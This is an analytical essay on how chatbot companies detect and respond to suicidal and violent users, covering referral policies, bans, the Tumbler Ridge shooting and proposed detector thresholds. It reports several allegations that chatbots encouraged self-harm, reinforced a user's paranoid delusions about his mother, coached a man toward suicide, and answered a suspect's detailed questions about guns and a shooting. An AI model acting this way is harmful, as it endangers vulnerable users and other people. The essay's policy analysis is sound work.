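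OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 court answer, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, and that the company's answer includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and life. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

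The number of flags and the number of referrals could both be accurate. ChatGPT could have recommended help a hundred times and still have encouraged Adam in other messages, which is the most important allegation. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations in general, which is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove that this happened to Adam.

### Reasons not to send the police

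OpenAI gave only privacy as a reason for its policy, but privacy alone can't explain it, because the company does report users who threaten others. The distinction makes more sense if it depends on who is at risk. An adult who endangers only themselves has a stronger claim to decide who finds out than someone who is planning to hurt a neighbour.

In 2017 Facebook, now part of Meta, began using software to look for signs of suicidal intent in posts and live videos. Reviewers checked what the software flagged and could contact emergency services near the user. Users couldn't opt out, and Facebook left out the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year.

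Some of those people may be alive because of a visit. But we can't tell from the number of people reached how many were in real danger, how many were hospitalized against their will, or whether they were glad afterwards that someone had stepped in. The Facebook users had usually posted where friends could see, so a friend could have called for help. A chatbot user has normally told nobody else, so a report is a bigger breach of privacy, but it's also less likely that anyone else will step in.

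The numbers would be much larger for a chatbot than for Facebook, whose total works out at about 67 people a week. If 1% of the 1.8 million ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal intent seemed to need a visit, OpenAI would make 18,000 reports a week to police forces and ambulance services around the world, often with little more than an email address and a rough location to give them.

A welfare visit can also harm the person it is meant to help. In the United States, armed police often make these visits, and in the Washington Post's records of fatal police shootings, about one in five of the people killed had a known mental illness. That figure doesn't measure the risk of a welfare visit, because many of those encounters began in other ways and the great majority of visits end without violence. A more common harm is probably an unwanted stay in hospital, as happened to some of the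 Florida pupils whose school software flagged them.

Some people hide suicidal thoughts even from their therapists. In 2020 the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber published a study of 66 therapy clients who had done so, and the most common reason was fear of practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation. The study doesn't show how ChatGPT users would react if OpenAI began calling the police, but some would probably hide suicidal thoughts too. They would then no longer get the careful replies and crisis resources, so a policy meant for a few people in immediate danger could leave many others with less help.

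### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

These arguments assume that a suicidal person who isn't reported may still get help somewhere else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who used ChatGPT as a therapist she called Harry, didn't get that help before she died by suicide in early February 2025. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, she hadn't told her parents, her best friend or her human therapist how bad things were. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop.

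ChatGPT suggested the 988 helpline, but NPR could not establish whether she contacted it. Axios writes that she asked for help with a suicide note, and that ChatGPT did not encourage her to die but did not report the danger either, "which a human therapist would be mandated to do". In many American states, however, therapists may break confidentiality in such a case but don't have to. Still, a therapist who knew of the danger could have asked more questions, written a safety plan with her or persuaded her to bring in her parents.

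Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If so, the privacy that let Sophie speak freely also let her avoid telling anyone who could act. But Sophie hid her thoughts from her therapist, so she might well have hidden them from a chatbot that could call the police, and she might then have told no one.

Trusted Contact didn't exist yet, and it might not have helped. Sophie would have had to name someone in advance, while she was hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her. The feature suits people who have already told someone. ChatGPT would probably help a person like Sophie more if it kept asking whom she could tell and offered to help her write the first message. OpenAI already provides conversation starters to users who have a trusted contact, and it could offer them to anyone in distress.

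The case for calling emergency services is much stronger when a user writes that they have already begun an attempt. Minutes could then matter, as they did for the Missouri girl whom a police officer reached after her school's software sent an alert. An exception for these cases would involve far fewer people than a general policy of reporting suicidal intent. Sending an ambulance, or a mental health crisis team where one is available, would also avoid some of the danger of a police visit. OpenAI would have to announce the exception clearly, and some users would still fear that it covered more than it did.

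### Whether banners and alerts lead people to help

Anthropic tells users that studies "consistently show" that crisis counselling reduces distress, but cites none. Even if that is right, it applies to people who contact a helpline and doesn't show how many do so after seeing a banner.

Better evidence comes from Koko, whose safety plan tool now appears on Claude. In a 2019 trial by Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock, software identified users of Koko's app who seemed to be in crisis, and the app referred them to crisis services. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use a referral. The most common reasons for not using one were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. The researchers randomly assigned some users a short extra exchange that addressed such obstacles. Among the 41.3% of participants who answered questions several hours later, use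 of crisis services was 23% higher in the group that got the exchange.

The result is self-reported, and most participants didn't answer, so the true effect could be smaller. The trial also had no group without referrals, so it can't show what a referral achieves on its own. It does suggest that a helpline number works better when the app also asks what is stopping the person from calling. An assistant could easily ask this in its reply.

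Chatbot companies have so far published figures on what they did, not on what happened to users. OpenAI told Fried that it was showing hotline resources to under-18s more often, but did not say whether any of them called. These figures are also easy to misread. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, but that number seems to come from OpenAI's 91% compliance score in tests of hard conversations, not from ordinary use.

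No company appears to have published how many people contact a helpline after seeing its banner, or how many alerts to parents and trusted contacts are justified. Some of this would be fairly easy to measure. Claude's banner links to a version of ThroughLine's directory with its own web address, so ThroughLine could presumably count the visits without seeing any conversations. A week after an alert, OpenAI could ask the parent or trusted contact whether the person had been in danger and whether the person had got help. The answers would be imperfect, since a suicidal person may deny being suicidal, but they would give a first estimate of the share of alerts that are justified.

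## What happens after a violence flag: human review, bans and police referrals

When ChatGPT's software flags an adult for suicide risk, OpenAI contacts another person only if the user has named that person in advance. After a violence flag, OpenAI may close the account, and if it believes the user is about to hurt somebody, it tells the police without asking the user. No other large chatbot company seems to have described its process in as much detail as OpenAI did in its April 2026 statement on community safety.

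### From the flag to the police

| Stage | Who decides | The decision | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software | Whether the user's messages or behaviour suggest a violation or a danger | A flag, or nothing |
| First review | Trained reviewers | Whether the user has broken the rules, and whether they may carry out violence | Dismissal, a ban, a deeper investigation |
| Deeper investigation | OpenAI, with mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | Whether harm to other people is imminent and credible | A police referral, or none |

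Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT about the manager who fired him, then writes that she "won't be smiling on Friday". The software flags the remark, and a reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the account. The reviewer can dismiss the flag if the man has been preparing for an employment tribunal hearing on Friday. But if he has been asking where she parks, the reviewer would probably ban him and pass the case on for deeper investigation.

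A ban depends on whether a user broke the rules, while a police referral depends on whether the user seems dangerous. A bored teenager who keeps demanding a plan for an attack may break the rules without being a danger to anyone. A user who calmly describes a decision to kill a relative, but asks for no help with it, is far more worrying. OpenAI says most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. It investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply and assesses their risk using "structured criteria" that it hasn't published.

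OpenAI also doesn't explain how long each stage takes, what it sends to the police or whether it ever tells users it has reported them. Users can appeal a ban, but they can't challenge a referral they don't know about.

### What other companies say they do

Anthropic, Google and Meta have general rules that would allow a referral, but these reveal little about when they would make one. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose personal data when it decides this is necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Google's policy on government requests, which covers all its services, allows disclosure to an agency if Google reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. It gives bomb threats and school shootings as examples. Meta's Community Standards, which it wrote mainly for social media posts, commit it to working with the police when it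 sees a genuine risk of physical harm.

Character.AI's public statements have mostly been about protecting teenagers, mainly by ending their open-ended chats. The company doesn't appear to have explained when it would report an adult user to the police, although its characters encouraged violence in some of the CCDH tests.

None of the four companies seems to have published how many users it has reported over chatbot conversations, or said whether a person reads every violence flag. They may have careful procedures that they keep private. But a user of Claude or Gemini can't find out what would lead to a police visit, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reports more people than its competitors or is just more open about it.

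### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police alleged she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

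OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 after its software flagged conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence. Reviewers also considered a police referral. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's policy at the time required signs of "credible and imminent planning" before a police referral. The company decided that the conversations did not meet this standard and did not alert the police.

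Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI found that account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) released her name, and then gave it to investigators.

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, where federal officials expressed "disappointment" that the company hadn't warned the police. Two days later, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Solomon that under the company's newer rules "we would refer the account banned in June 2025" if OpenAI discovered it now. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the software's thresholds for flagging violence. In late May, Giansante wrote that OpenAI had yet to provide a plan for meeting its commitments.

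The software flagged Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025, and people read the flagged conversations. A lower threshold for flagging would therefore have made no difference to that account. It might have helped with her second account, but O'Leary didn't disclose when Van Rootselaar opened it or what she wrote there.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to recently banned accounts and might have found this one. The letter doesn't mention such a check. Rechecking banned accounts would be sensible whenever the criteria change, because reviewers have already judged those accounts serious.

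Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved lives. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, believes OpenAI had a chance to prevent the killings. But police would have received a report about a teenager's violent scenarios, perhaps with no named target, about eight months before the attack. They might have visited once and found no grounds to do more.

The best argument for telling the police is that they could have combined the chats with other information. CP24, a Canadian news channel, reported that Van Rootselaar had also created an online game simulating a massacre in a shopping mall, and investigators are looking into her access to weapons at home. OpenAI probably knew about neither. A threat assessment team with all this information would have had much more reason to worry than a reviewer who saw only the conversations.

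The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many other accounts it banned for similar conversations that summer, and most of those users presumably haven't attacked anyone. The police have the transcripts, and Eby expects the public to see them eventually through some kind of inquiry. Until then, outsiders have only secondhand descriptions of what alarmed the staff.

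### Target, means and timing

The biggest change to OpenAI's rules is that reviewers no longer need a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack before they can refer a case. OpenAI's reason is that someone may pose an imminent danger without discussing all these things with a chatbot.

Suppose a student writes for weeks that his classmates deserve to die, says he is "nearly ready" and asks ChatGPT to help him write a message explaining himself to his parents. He never mentions a place, a weapon or a day. A rule that required all three would allow a ban at most, but the new rule lets reviewers treat "nearly ready" and the farewell message as reasons to refer him to the police.

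This is closer to how threat assessment professionals work, since they look at a person's whole behaviour instead of waiting for a complete plan. Waiting for a plan also makes a careful attacker, who reveals little, easier to miss than an angry boaster, who may name a victim and a day without meaning it.

But the standard is harder to apply consistently. OpenAI still requires a risk to be both imminent and credible, so when a user gives no date, reviewers have to judge from other signs whether an attack is close. A professional would interview the person and talk to their family or school, while an OpenAI reviewer normally has only the account. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the student, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its reviewers agree with each other or with the experts who advise them.

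### The people who read flagged chats

OpenAI says it trains its reviewers on its policies, limits their access to users' information and binds them to confidentiality. In August 2025 it said a "small team" handles cases of planned harm to others. It hasn't published how many reviewers it has, what qualifications they need, how long their training lasts or how many flags are waiting. It aims to review Trusted Contact cases within an hour but hasn't announced a target for violence cases.

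The best-known reporting on this work is "Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help", an investigation presented by the Pulitzer Center. It introduces a woman called Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. The comparison is apt because people tell ChatGPT things they have never posted anywhere or told a friend, while a social media moderator mostly reads what people have chosen to show others.

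A backlog matters more for violence than for most moderation. Taking four days to review a spam account does little harm, but a user who writes on Monday about an attack on Wednesday may have acted by then. Lowering the flagging threshold makes the delay worse unless the company also hires more reviewers. At five minutes each, the roughly 120,000 false violence flags a week in the earlier calculation would take 10,000 hours, a full week's work for 250 reviewers. A "tiny group" would have to skip most of them or read very fast.

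*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to show that OpenAI also has people other than safety reviewers read users' prompts to improve its models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell users. This reading has a different purpose from safety review, and someone who accepts one may well object to the other. A company that wants users to trust its safety reviewers should make the difference clear, since users who learn that strangers read their chats are unlikely to distinguish between the two.

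### What a ban achieves

A ban takes away a tool that might help someone plan an attack or feed an obsession. It also shows the user that their behavior was unacceptable. OpenAI describes its policy on using its tools to assist violence as "zero-tolerance".

However, Van Rootselaar's second account shows how easily a ban can fail. Even when a ban works, the user can turn to another company's chatbot, which has no record of what happened on ChatGPT. The companies don't appear to have a shared system to warn one another about users they have banned for violence. Such a system would also spread any mistakes, so an angry joke on one service could get a person banned from all of them.

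A ban also stops the company from seeing the person's later chats. In June 2025, OpenAI's referral rule had it looking for signs of imminent planning, but its ban closed the account where those signs might later have appeared. If a case is serious enough for a ban but not for a police referral, the company has to make its final decision with only the information it has at the time of the ban.

Keeping the account open to watch it would solve that problem but create others. The company would be secretly monitoring someone it suspects of planning violence, while its chatbot kept talking to them and perhaps made a mistake that helped them. If the person then attacked somebody, the company would find it very hard to defend having watched. Secret monitoring could be justified for a day or two while investigators finish their work, but hardly for eight months.

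The ban may also end the only conversation aimed at calming the person, and a user with a grievance may see it as another rejection. A user loses little support if the chatbot had spent weeks elaborating their revenge fantasies, but one who was only venting loses something useful, at least until an appeal succeeds.

Companies have less drastic options than a permanent ban. The temporary pauses that OpenAI plans would interrupt an obsession without cutting the user off for good. A company could also let the user keep an account on which the chatbot refuses to discuss violence but still talks about a lost job or a divorce. If it does ban the user, the message announcing the ban could name a local service for people who are afraid of what they might do.

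Some teenagers' parents get an alert when their child is banned, but adults have no similar step between a ban and a police referral. Trusted Contact, the nearest equivalent for adults, covers only suicide. Extending it to violence would be risky, because people often threaten those closest to them. A man who has named his brother as his contact may be writing about killing that brother. The brother would want to know, but a short automated message could set off the confrontation he needs to avoid.

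### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI wrote that it made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell from the total whether the looser criteria have led to more reports. Rijo also points out that OpenAI didn't separate threats against particular people from broader plots.

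OpenAI's total works out at about 15 police referrals a week, or one for every 80 million weekly users, far fewer than the roughly 1,300 a week in the earlier example. Its reviewers may be much stricter about whom they refer than the example assumed, or may never see many of the flags, or ChatGPT may have fewer attackers among its users. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many accounts it flags, reviews and bans for violence.

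OpenAI's figure of "over 200" violence referrals is needlessly vague, since the company already publishes an exact count for another kind of report. Its Trust & transparency page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, around 300 times its current rate of violence referrals. That number is so much higher partly because an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime and software can match it against known material, whereas a violent sentence may mean nothing. American law also requires companies to report the images.

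More information should come from the promised Community Safety Report, which OpenAI intends to update every six months. The company says it will explain how it detects and investigates these cases, give anonymised examples and include "relevant data". It will choose the examples itself, and it has a reason to prefer successful referrals to embarrassing ones. The most useful addition would be police findings on how many of the people referred were dangerous, how many weren't, and how often nobody could tell. OpenAI would need police forces to report back, which some may refuse to do while a case is open.

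### The father in Brazil

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about disrupting plots. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

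Police arrested him on 19 June 2026. Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026) reports that he was suspected of wanting to avoid paying child support. Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reports that the arrest came one day before he allegedly planned to kill his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may well have saved the boy's life, which is a strong reason for having the system.

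The man denies guilt, although Diário do Nordeste reported that he had "confessed" the plan in his messages. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

The missing replies could matter a great deal. A user's "yes, on Saturday" may answer a question about a murder or about a scene in a story, and ChatGPT may have suggested details that later look like the user's own ideas. The replies could also count against the user, for instance if ChatGPT repeatedly asked whether he was serious. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts in Brazil question the limits of this kind of evidence and stress that the conversations need to be analysed in full. If the lawyer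 is right, OpenAI should start including the replies, because this is easy to do and investigators can't properly judge half a conversation. In an emergency, it could send the most urgent messages first and the rest within hours.

The case also can't be one of the 200 or more referrals that OpenAI counted, because the arrest took place in June and so the referral came before the quarter began. That leaves even less public evidence about what those referrals achieved.

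No OpenAI referral seems to have been publicly identified as a clear mistake, but this is weak evidence that there have been none. The company doesn't publish outcomes, and people whom the police have visited and cleared have little reason to tell a newspaper that a chatbot company suspected them of planning a murder. They may not even know who reported them. A company can mistake a joke for a threat, as happened when Snapchat reported a Florida girl and police arrested her. Police might also visit the wrong person if someone typed threats while using another person's account. Even perfect records wouldn't identify every error, because a cleared suspect may have been harmless all along or may have changed their mind because of the visit.

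### Whether to report more people

In August 2025, two months after banning Van Rootselaar, OpenAI mentioned in a long blog post that it might refer threats against others to the police. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai described the public anger that followed. Six months later, people were furious that OpenAI had not reported Van Rootselaar to the police.

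Some of the victims' families have gone to court over the company's silence. Eby said OpenAI's assurance about its new rules was "cold comfort" to them. He wants a national minimum threshold for reporting that applies to every AI company, because he doesn't trust the companies to set their own. Giansante also argues for a legal duty to report, reasoning that companies will tend to do nothing if they face no consequences for a bad decision.

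That was probably a fair description of the incentives in June 2025, but it is less convincing now. OpenAI has good reason to report too many people, because missing an attacker can lead to lawsuits, a government summons and months of terrible publicity, while a mistaken referral mostly harms someone the public never hears about.

The civil-liberties argument against a lower threshold is that it would refer more people to the police, most of whom have committed no crime. A police file or an armed visit can do them lasting harm even if officers quickly recognize the mistake. The harm is likely to be greater for people the police already treat with suspicion and those whose dialect or language the classifiers handle badly. Everyone else is harmed too if people stop talking honestly about anger or intrusive thoughts. OpenAI says that it consults civil-liberties and law enforcement experts and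 tries to balance safety against privacy, but it hasn't explained how much weight it gives to each.

The police would benefit from earlier warnings but would have to check all of them. The RCMP doesn't appear to have asked publicly for a particular threshold. The ministers who met OpenAI asked for a direct contact with Canadian police, which would make each report more useful without increasing the number of reports. In Brazil, the warning went through the FBI and a ministry before it reached the police who made the arrest. That route might be too slow in another case.

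There is a good case for lowering the referral threshold somewhat, at least for the few accounts that trained reviewers have already read and found alarming. The case for having software flag many more conversations is much weaker, because that would expose far more private chats and slow the review of dangerous ones. A lower threshold would also be safer if the first response were a conversation with a local threat assessment team, where one exists, rather than an armed visit.

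Canadian officials have discussed another possibility with OpenAI, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police need to know. They would understand local conditions better than a reviewer in another country, and they wouldn't have a company's reputation to protect. But outsiders working with the government would then be reading users' private conversations before anyone had decided that those users were dangerous.

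## People who threaten both themselves and others

Some people want to kill someone else and then die. They fit neither of OpenAI's two procedures, under which it keeps most suicidal users' conversations private and reports some users who threaten others to the police. People who want both are rare. Although many mass attackers were suicidal, very few suicidal people kill anyone else.

### How far suicide and violence overlap

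The psychologist Jillian Peterson and the sociologist James Densley built a database of people who committed mass public shootings in the United States. Of 172 perpetrators between 1966 and 2019, about 30% were suicidal before the shooting and another 39% during it. Among school pupils who attacked schools, 92% were suicidal before or during the attack. Other studies give different figures, partly because they cover different attacks. The US Secret Service and Department of Education found past suicidal thoughts or attempts in 78% of 41 school attackers, while the FBI found signs of suicidal thinking or behaviour in 48% of 63 "active shooters" of all ages. All these researchers already knew that the people they studied had carried out attacks, so they may have read too much into old remarks.

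The killer in a murder-suicide is suicidal by definition, but may never have told anyone. A 1992 review by Peter Marzuk and colleagues estimated that murder-suicides cause 1,000 to 1,500 deaths a year in the United States, including the killers' own. Each involves at least one victim, so at most about 750 of the dead are killers. A 2023 federal survey estimated that about 12.8 million American adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Even if every killer were among them, killers would make up about one in 17,000 of that group.

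Bayes' rule gives the chance that a suicidal user is also preparing an attack:

*P*(attack | suicidal) = *P*(attack) × *P*(suicidal | attack) ÷ *P*(suicidal)

The earlier calculation assumed that one ChatGPT user in ten million is preparing an attack. Suppose 70% of them show explicit signs of suicidal intent in their chats that week, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for all users:

0.0000001 × 0.70 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 0.000047, or 1 in 21,000

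The 70% is a high estimate, because many attackers in the database became suicidal only during the attack and others might never tell a chatbot they were suicidal. With these numbers, a suicidal statement makes an attack nearly 500 times as likely, but the chance is still tiny. If OpenAI reported all 1.8 million of these users to the police, 84 would be attackers.

Less extreme violence is more common, and its link with self-harm is easier to measure. A 2017 study by Hanna Sahlin and colleagues followed about 1.8 million young Swedes. Those who had received clinical care for self-harm were about five times as likely as others to be convicted of a violent crime. Adjusting for mental illness and social background reduced this to about 1.8 times as likely.

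A suicide threat is a much stronger warning of violence to others when a controlling partner makes it. In 2006 Jane Koziol-McLain and colleagues studied women whose partners had killed them and then themselves, and compared these women with other abused women. A partner's earlier suicide threats were one of two risk factors specific to these killings. "I can't live without her" is therefore more worrying from a man who keeps contacting a woman after she has blocked him than from a widower.

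Threat assessment professionals treat suicidal thinking as one sign among several that someone may become violent. A widely used list of warning behaviours by the psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues includes "last resort", meaning signs that someone feels trapped and sees violence as the only way out. Fear of prison or death is also less likely to deter someone who doesn't expect to survive.

### What the chatbots saw and did

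Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people and wounding at least five at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial won't start until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). Prosecutors have released more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT. Orlando Weekly reports that he made suicidal statements from March 2024 until the night before the shooting, when he wrote that God had given up on him.

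On the day of the shooting, Ikner asked ChatGPT what the point of life was if everybody saw him as a bug, and it tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He went on to ask about news coverage, guns and the student union, and ChatGPT answered in detail. In earlier conversations, it had suggested a counsellor and mentioned a crisis line without giving the number.

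OpenAI denies wrongdoing. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports the company's response that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available elsewhere and didn't encourage harm. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting, it found an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police. It didn't answer Florida reporters' questions about how its reporting system works, so the public can't tell whether its software flagged any of these messages for suicide or violence.

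The software flagged the danger in the case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. In March 2026, Zhou began writing to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill her. According to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, the arrest affidavit quotes an emergency notice in which OpenAI said that Zhou had described a plan for a murder-suicide and was tracking his ex-girlfriend's schedule.

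Human reviewers read the flagged chats and OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared them with threatening texts he had sent the woman and arrested him on 29 May. *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives this timeline and says he was released on bail after two days, but CNN Chile reported that he had been in custody since May.

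Zhou pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said Zhou had been struggling with his mental health and never owned the guns he boasted about to ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His plea establishes that he made criminal threats, but nobody can know whether he would have carried them out. The woman had good reason to fear him either way, because he was also harassing her directly.

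As in the Brazilian case, the police seem to have received only the user's side of the conversation. An officer who read two months of Zhou's messages said they contained none of ChatGPT's replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The officer thought the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Without the replies, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT calmed Zhou, encouraged him or offered him crisis resources.

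Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT reportedly linked to first murder*, the Wall Street Journal first reported his long exchanges with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot supported his delusion that his mother and others were plotting against him. His mother's heirs have sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

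The chats that Soelberg posted online reportedly contain no plan to kill his mother or himself, although in one late message he wrote about being with ChatGPT in another life. The clearest sign of danger was his delusion about his mother, whom he lived with. OpenAI may hold other chats with more evidence of intent, but if the public ones are typical, a detector for suicidal or violent intent would have found very little.

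Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025 after two months of intense conversations with Google's Gemini. His father's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot drew him into an imagined war, sent him on a mission that could have killed bystanders, and then coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes Google as saying that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give a helpline number and then continue the same story.

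According to the complaint, Google's software flagged his account 38 times for a "sensitive query", a label that covered self-harm, violence and illegal activity. It also alleges that nobody reviewed the exchanges and that Google never restricted the account, IBTimes UK reports. The family's lawyer was more cautious, telling Fortune (2026) that it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached Google's human reviewers.

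### What goes wrong when a case takes only one route

The context system that OpenAI announced in May 2026 covers both self-harm and violence. A self-harm flag leads to private support and a violence flag leads to an investigation, but the company hasn't said which follows when a user shows signs of both. Zhou's case suggests that danger to another person takes priority.

That priority makes sense. If OpenAI had treated Zhou only as suicidal, he might have seen a helpline number, and the woman would have had no protection. An alert to a trusted contact could have made things worse. A man might name his girlfriend as his contact, then start planning to kill her and himself after she leaves him. If OpenAI asks her to get in touch with him without mentioning the threat, she might go straight to his flat. Reviewers should therefore check for threats against a trusted contact or parent before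 alerting that person.

Treating a suicidal person only as a threat can also be dangerous, because a ban or an arrest may convince them that they have nothing left to lose, and a police visit can be deadly. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, came to believe that OpenAI had killed "Juliet", a persona he had fallen in love with on ChatGPT. He threatened the company's staff, and police later shot him dead during a violent episode, according to the OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025). The New York Times reported that his father had called the police and warned them that his son was mentally ill. OpenAI's reporting system played no part in that visit, but a referral to police could lead to a similar encounter.

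Someone can also mention both suicide and violence without being dangerous to anybody. A woman whose husband beats her may write that she can't go on and wishes he were dead. If a company treats this as a murder-suicide threat, it may send the police after her when she needs protection from him.

The court in Zhou's case combined control with care. It ordered two years of electronic monitoring, no contact with the woman, and a psychological programme, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A company can't order any of these measures, but it can tell the police that the person they are about to visit may be suicidal, as OpenAI did in its notice about Zhou.

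### How clinicians handle the same problem

Emergency department clinicians often use the same interview to ask a distressed patient about thoughts of suicide and of hurting others. If the patient reports both, the clinician explores each one separately. The clinician asks whom the patient wants to hurt, whether there is a plan, whether the patient could carry it out, and what has stopped them so far. The clinician may use the Columbia scale for suicide risk and the HCR-20, a structured guide covering 20 risk factors, for violence.

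Treatment can address both dangers together. Removing guns from the home protects the patient and everyone else there, and treating a psychosis may end the patient's belief that a relative is an enemy. Clinicians can contact the family, arrange to see the patient the next day or, in serious cases, admit the patient to hospital. Many also have a legal duty to protect a person whom a patient threatens.

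A chatbot can't examine the user, speak to the family, follow up the next day or check records. Time reports that an affidavit from an earlier arrest of Gavalas mentioned a history of domestic violence, which any clinician assessing him would want to know. Google's software presumably didn't have that information.

A chatbot may have information that no clinician has. A psychiatrist might get fifty minutes with a patient who is trying to seem well, whereas Zhou wrote out his threats over two months and Ikner sent ChatGPT messages for more than a year.

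### Separate detectors with a rule for mixed cases

The simplest solution is to score suicide and violence separately and treat a user who shows both as a special case. For example, a company could send a conversation to a human reviewer if either of these conditions is true:

*violence* ≥ 0.80

*violence* ≥ 0.50 and *self-harm intent* ≥ 0.80 within the past 30 days

These thresholds are invented. The second condition allows weaker evidence of violence to count when the person also seems suicidal. A high self-harm score alone never sends anyone to a violence reviewer. This matters because nearly all of the 1.8 million suicidal users each week threaten nobody.

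The earlier calculation shows how much this could help. The hypothetical violence detector flagged 108 attackers and about 120,000 harmless people a week. Suppose 70% of those attackers have written about suicide, compared with only 5% of the harmless people. Counting only flagged people who have written about suicide leaves about 76 attackers and 6,000 harmless people, so the share of attackers rises from one in 1,100 to one in 80. If 20% of the harmless people had written about suicide, which is plausible because people who rage at a chatbot are often miserable, the share would be one in 320.

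Whether someone threatens both themselves and others is useful for deciding which conversations to read first. But a company that reviewed only those conversations would miss 32 of the 108 attackers.

This design might have caught the danger in Ikner's chats. A journalism student could have asked his question about a shooting, and it would probably get a low score by itself, but it deserved a closer look because it came soon after a despairing message. The rule also needs to cover a long enough period, since his suicidal statements were spread over 13 months and OpenAI's safety summaries are temporary.

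Zhou's threats were explicit enough to trigger a violence detector without any special rule. The rule would probably have failed in Soelberg's case because his public chats contain neither a plan to kill nor a clear suicidal statement. A company could add a third score for delusions about a specific person. But many people with paranoid delusions never attack anyone, so a high score should lead to a more careful reply before it leads to a review.

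### One detector of acute risk, followed by a second judgement

A company could instead train one classifier to recognise that something is badly wrong, and then have a slower model decide whether the user, someone else, both or nobody is in danger. This would suit ambiguous messages such as "they'll all be sorry", because the second model could read the whole conversation.

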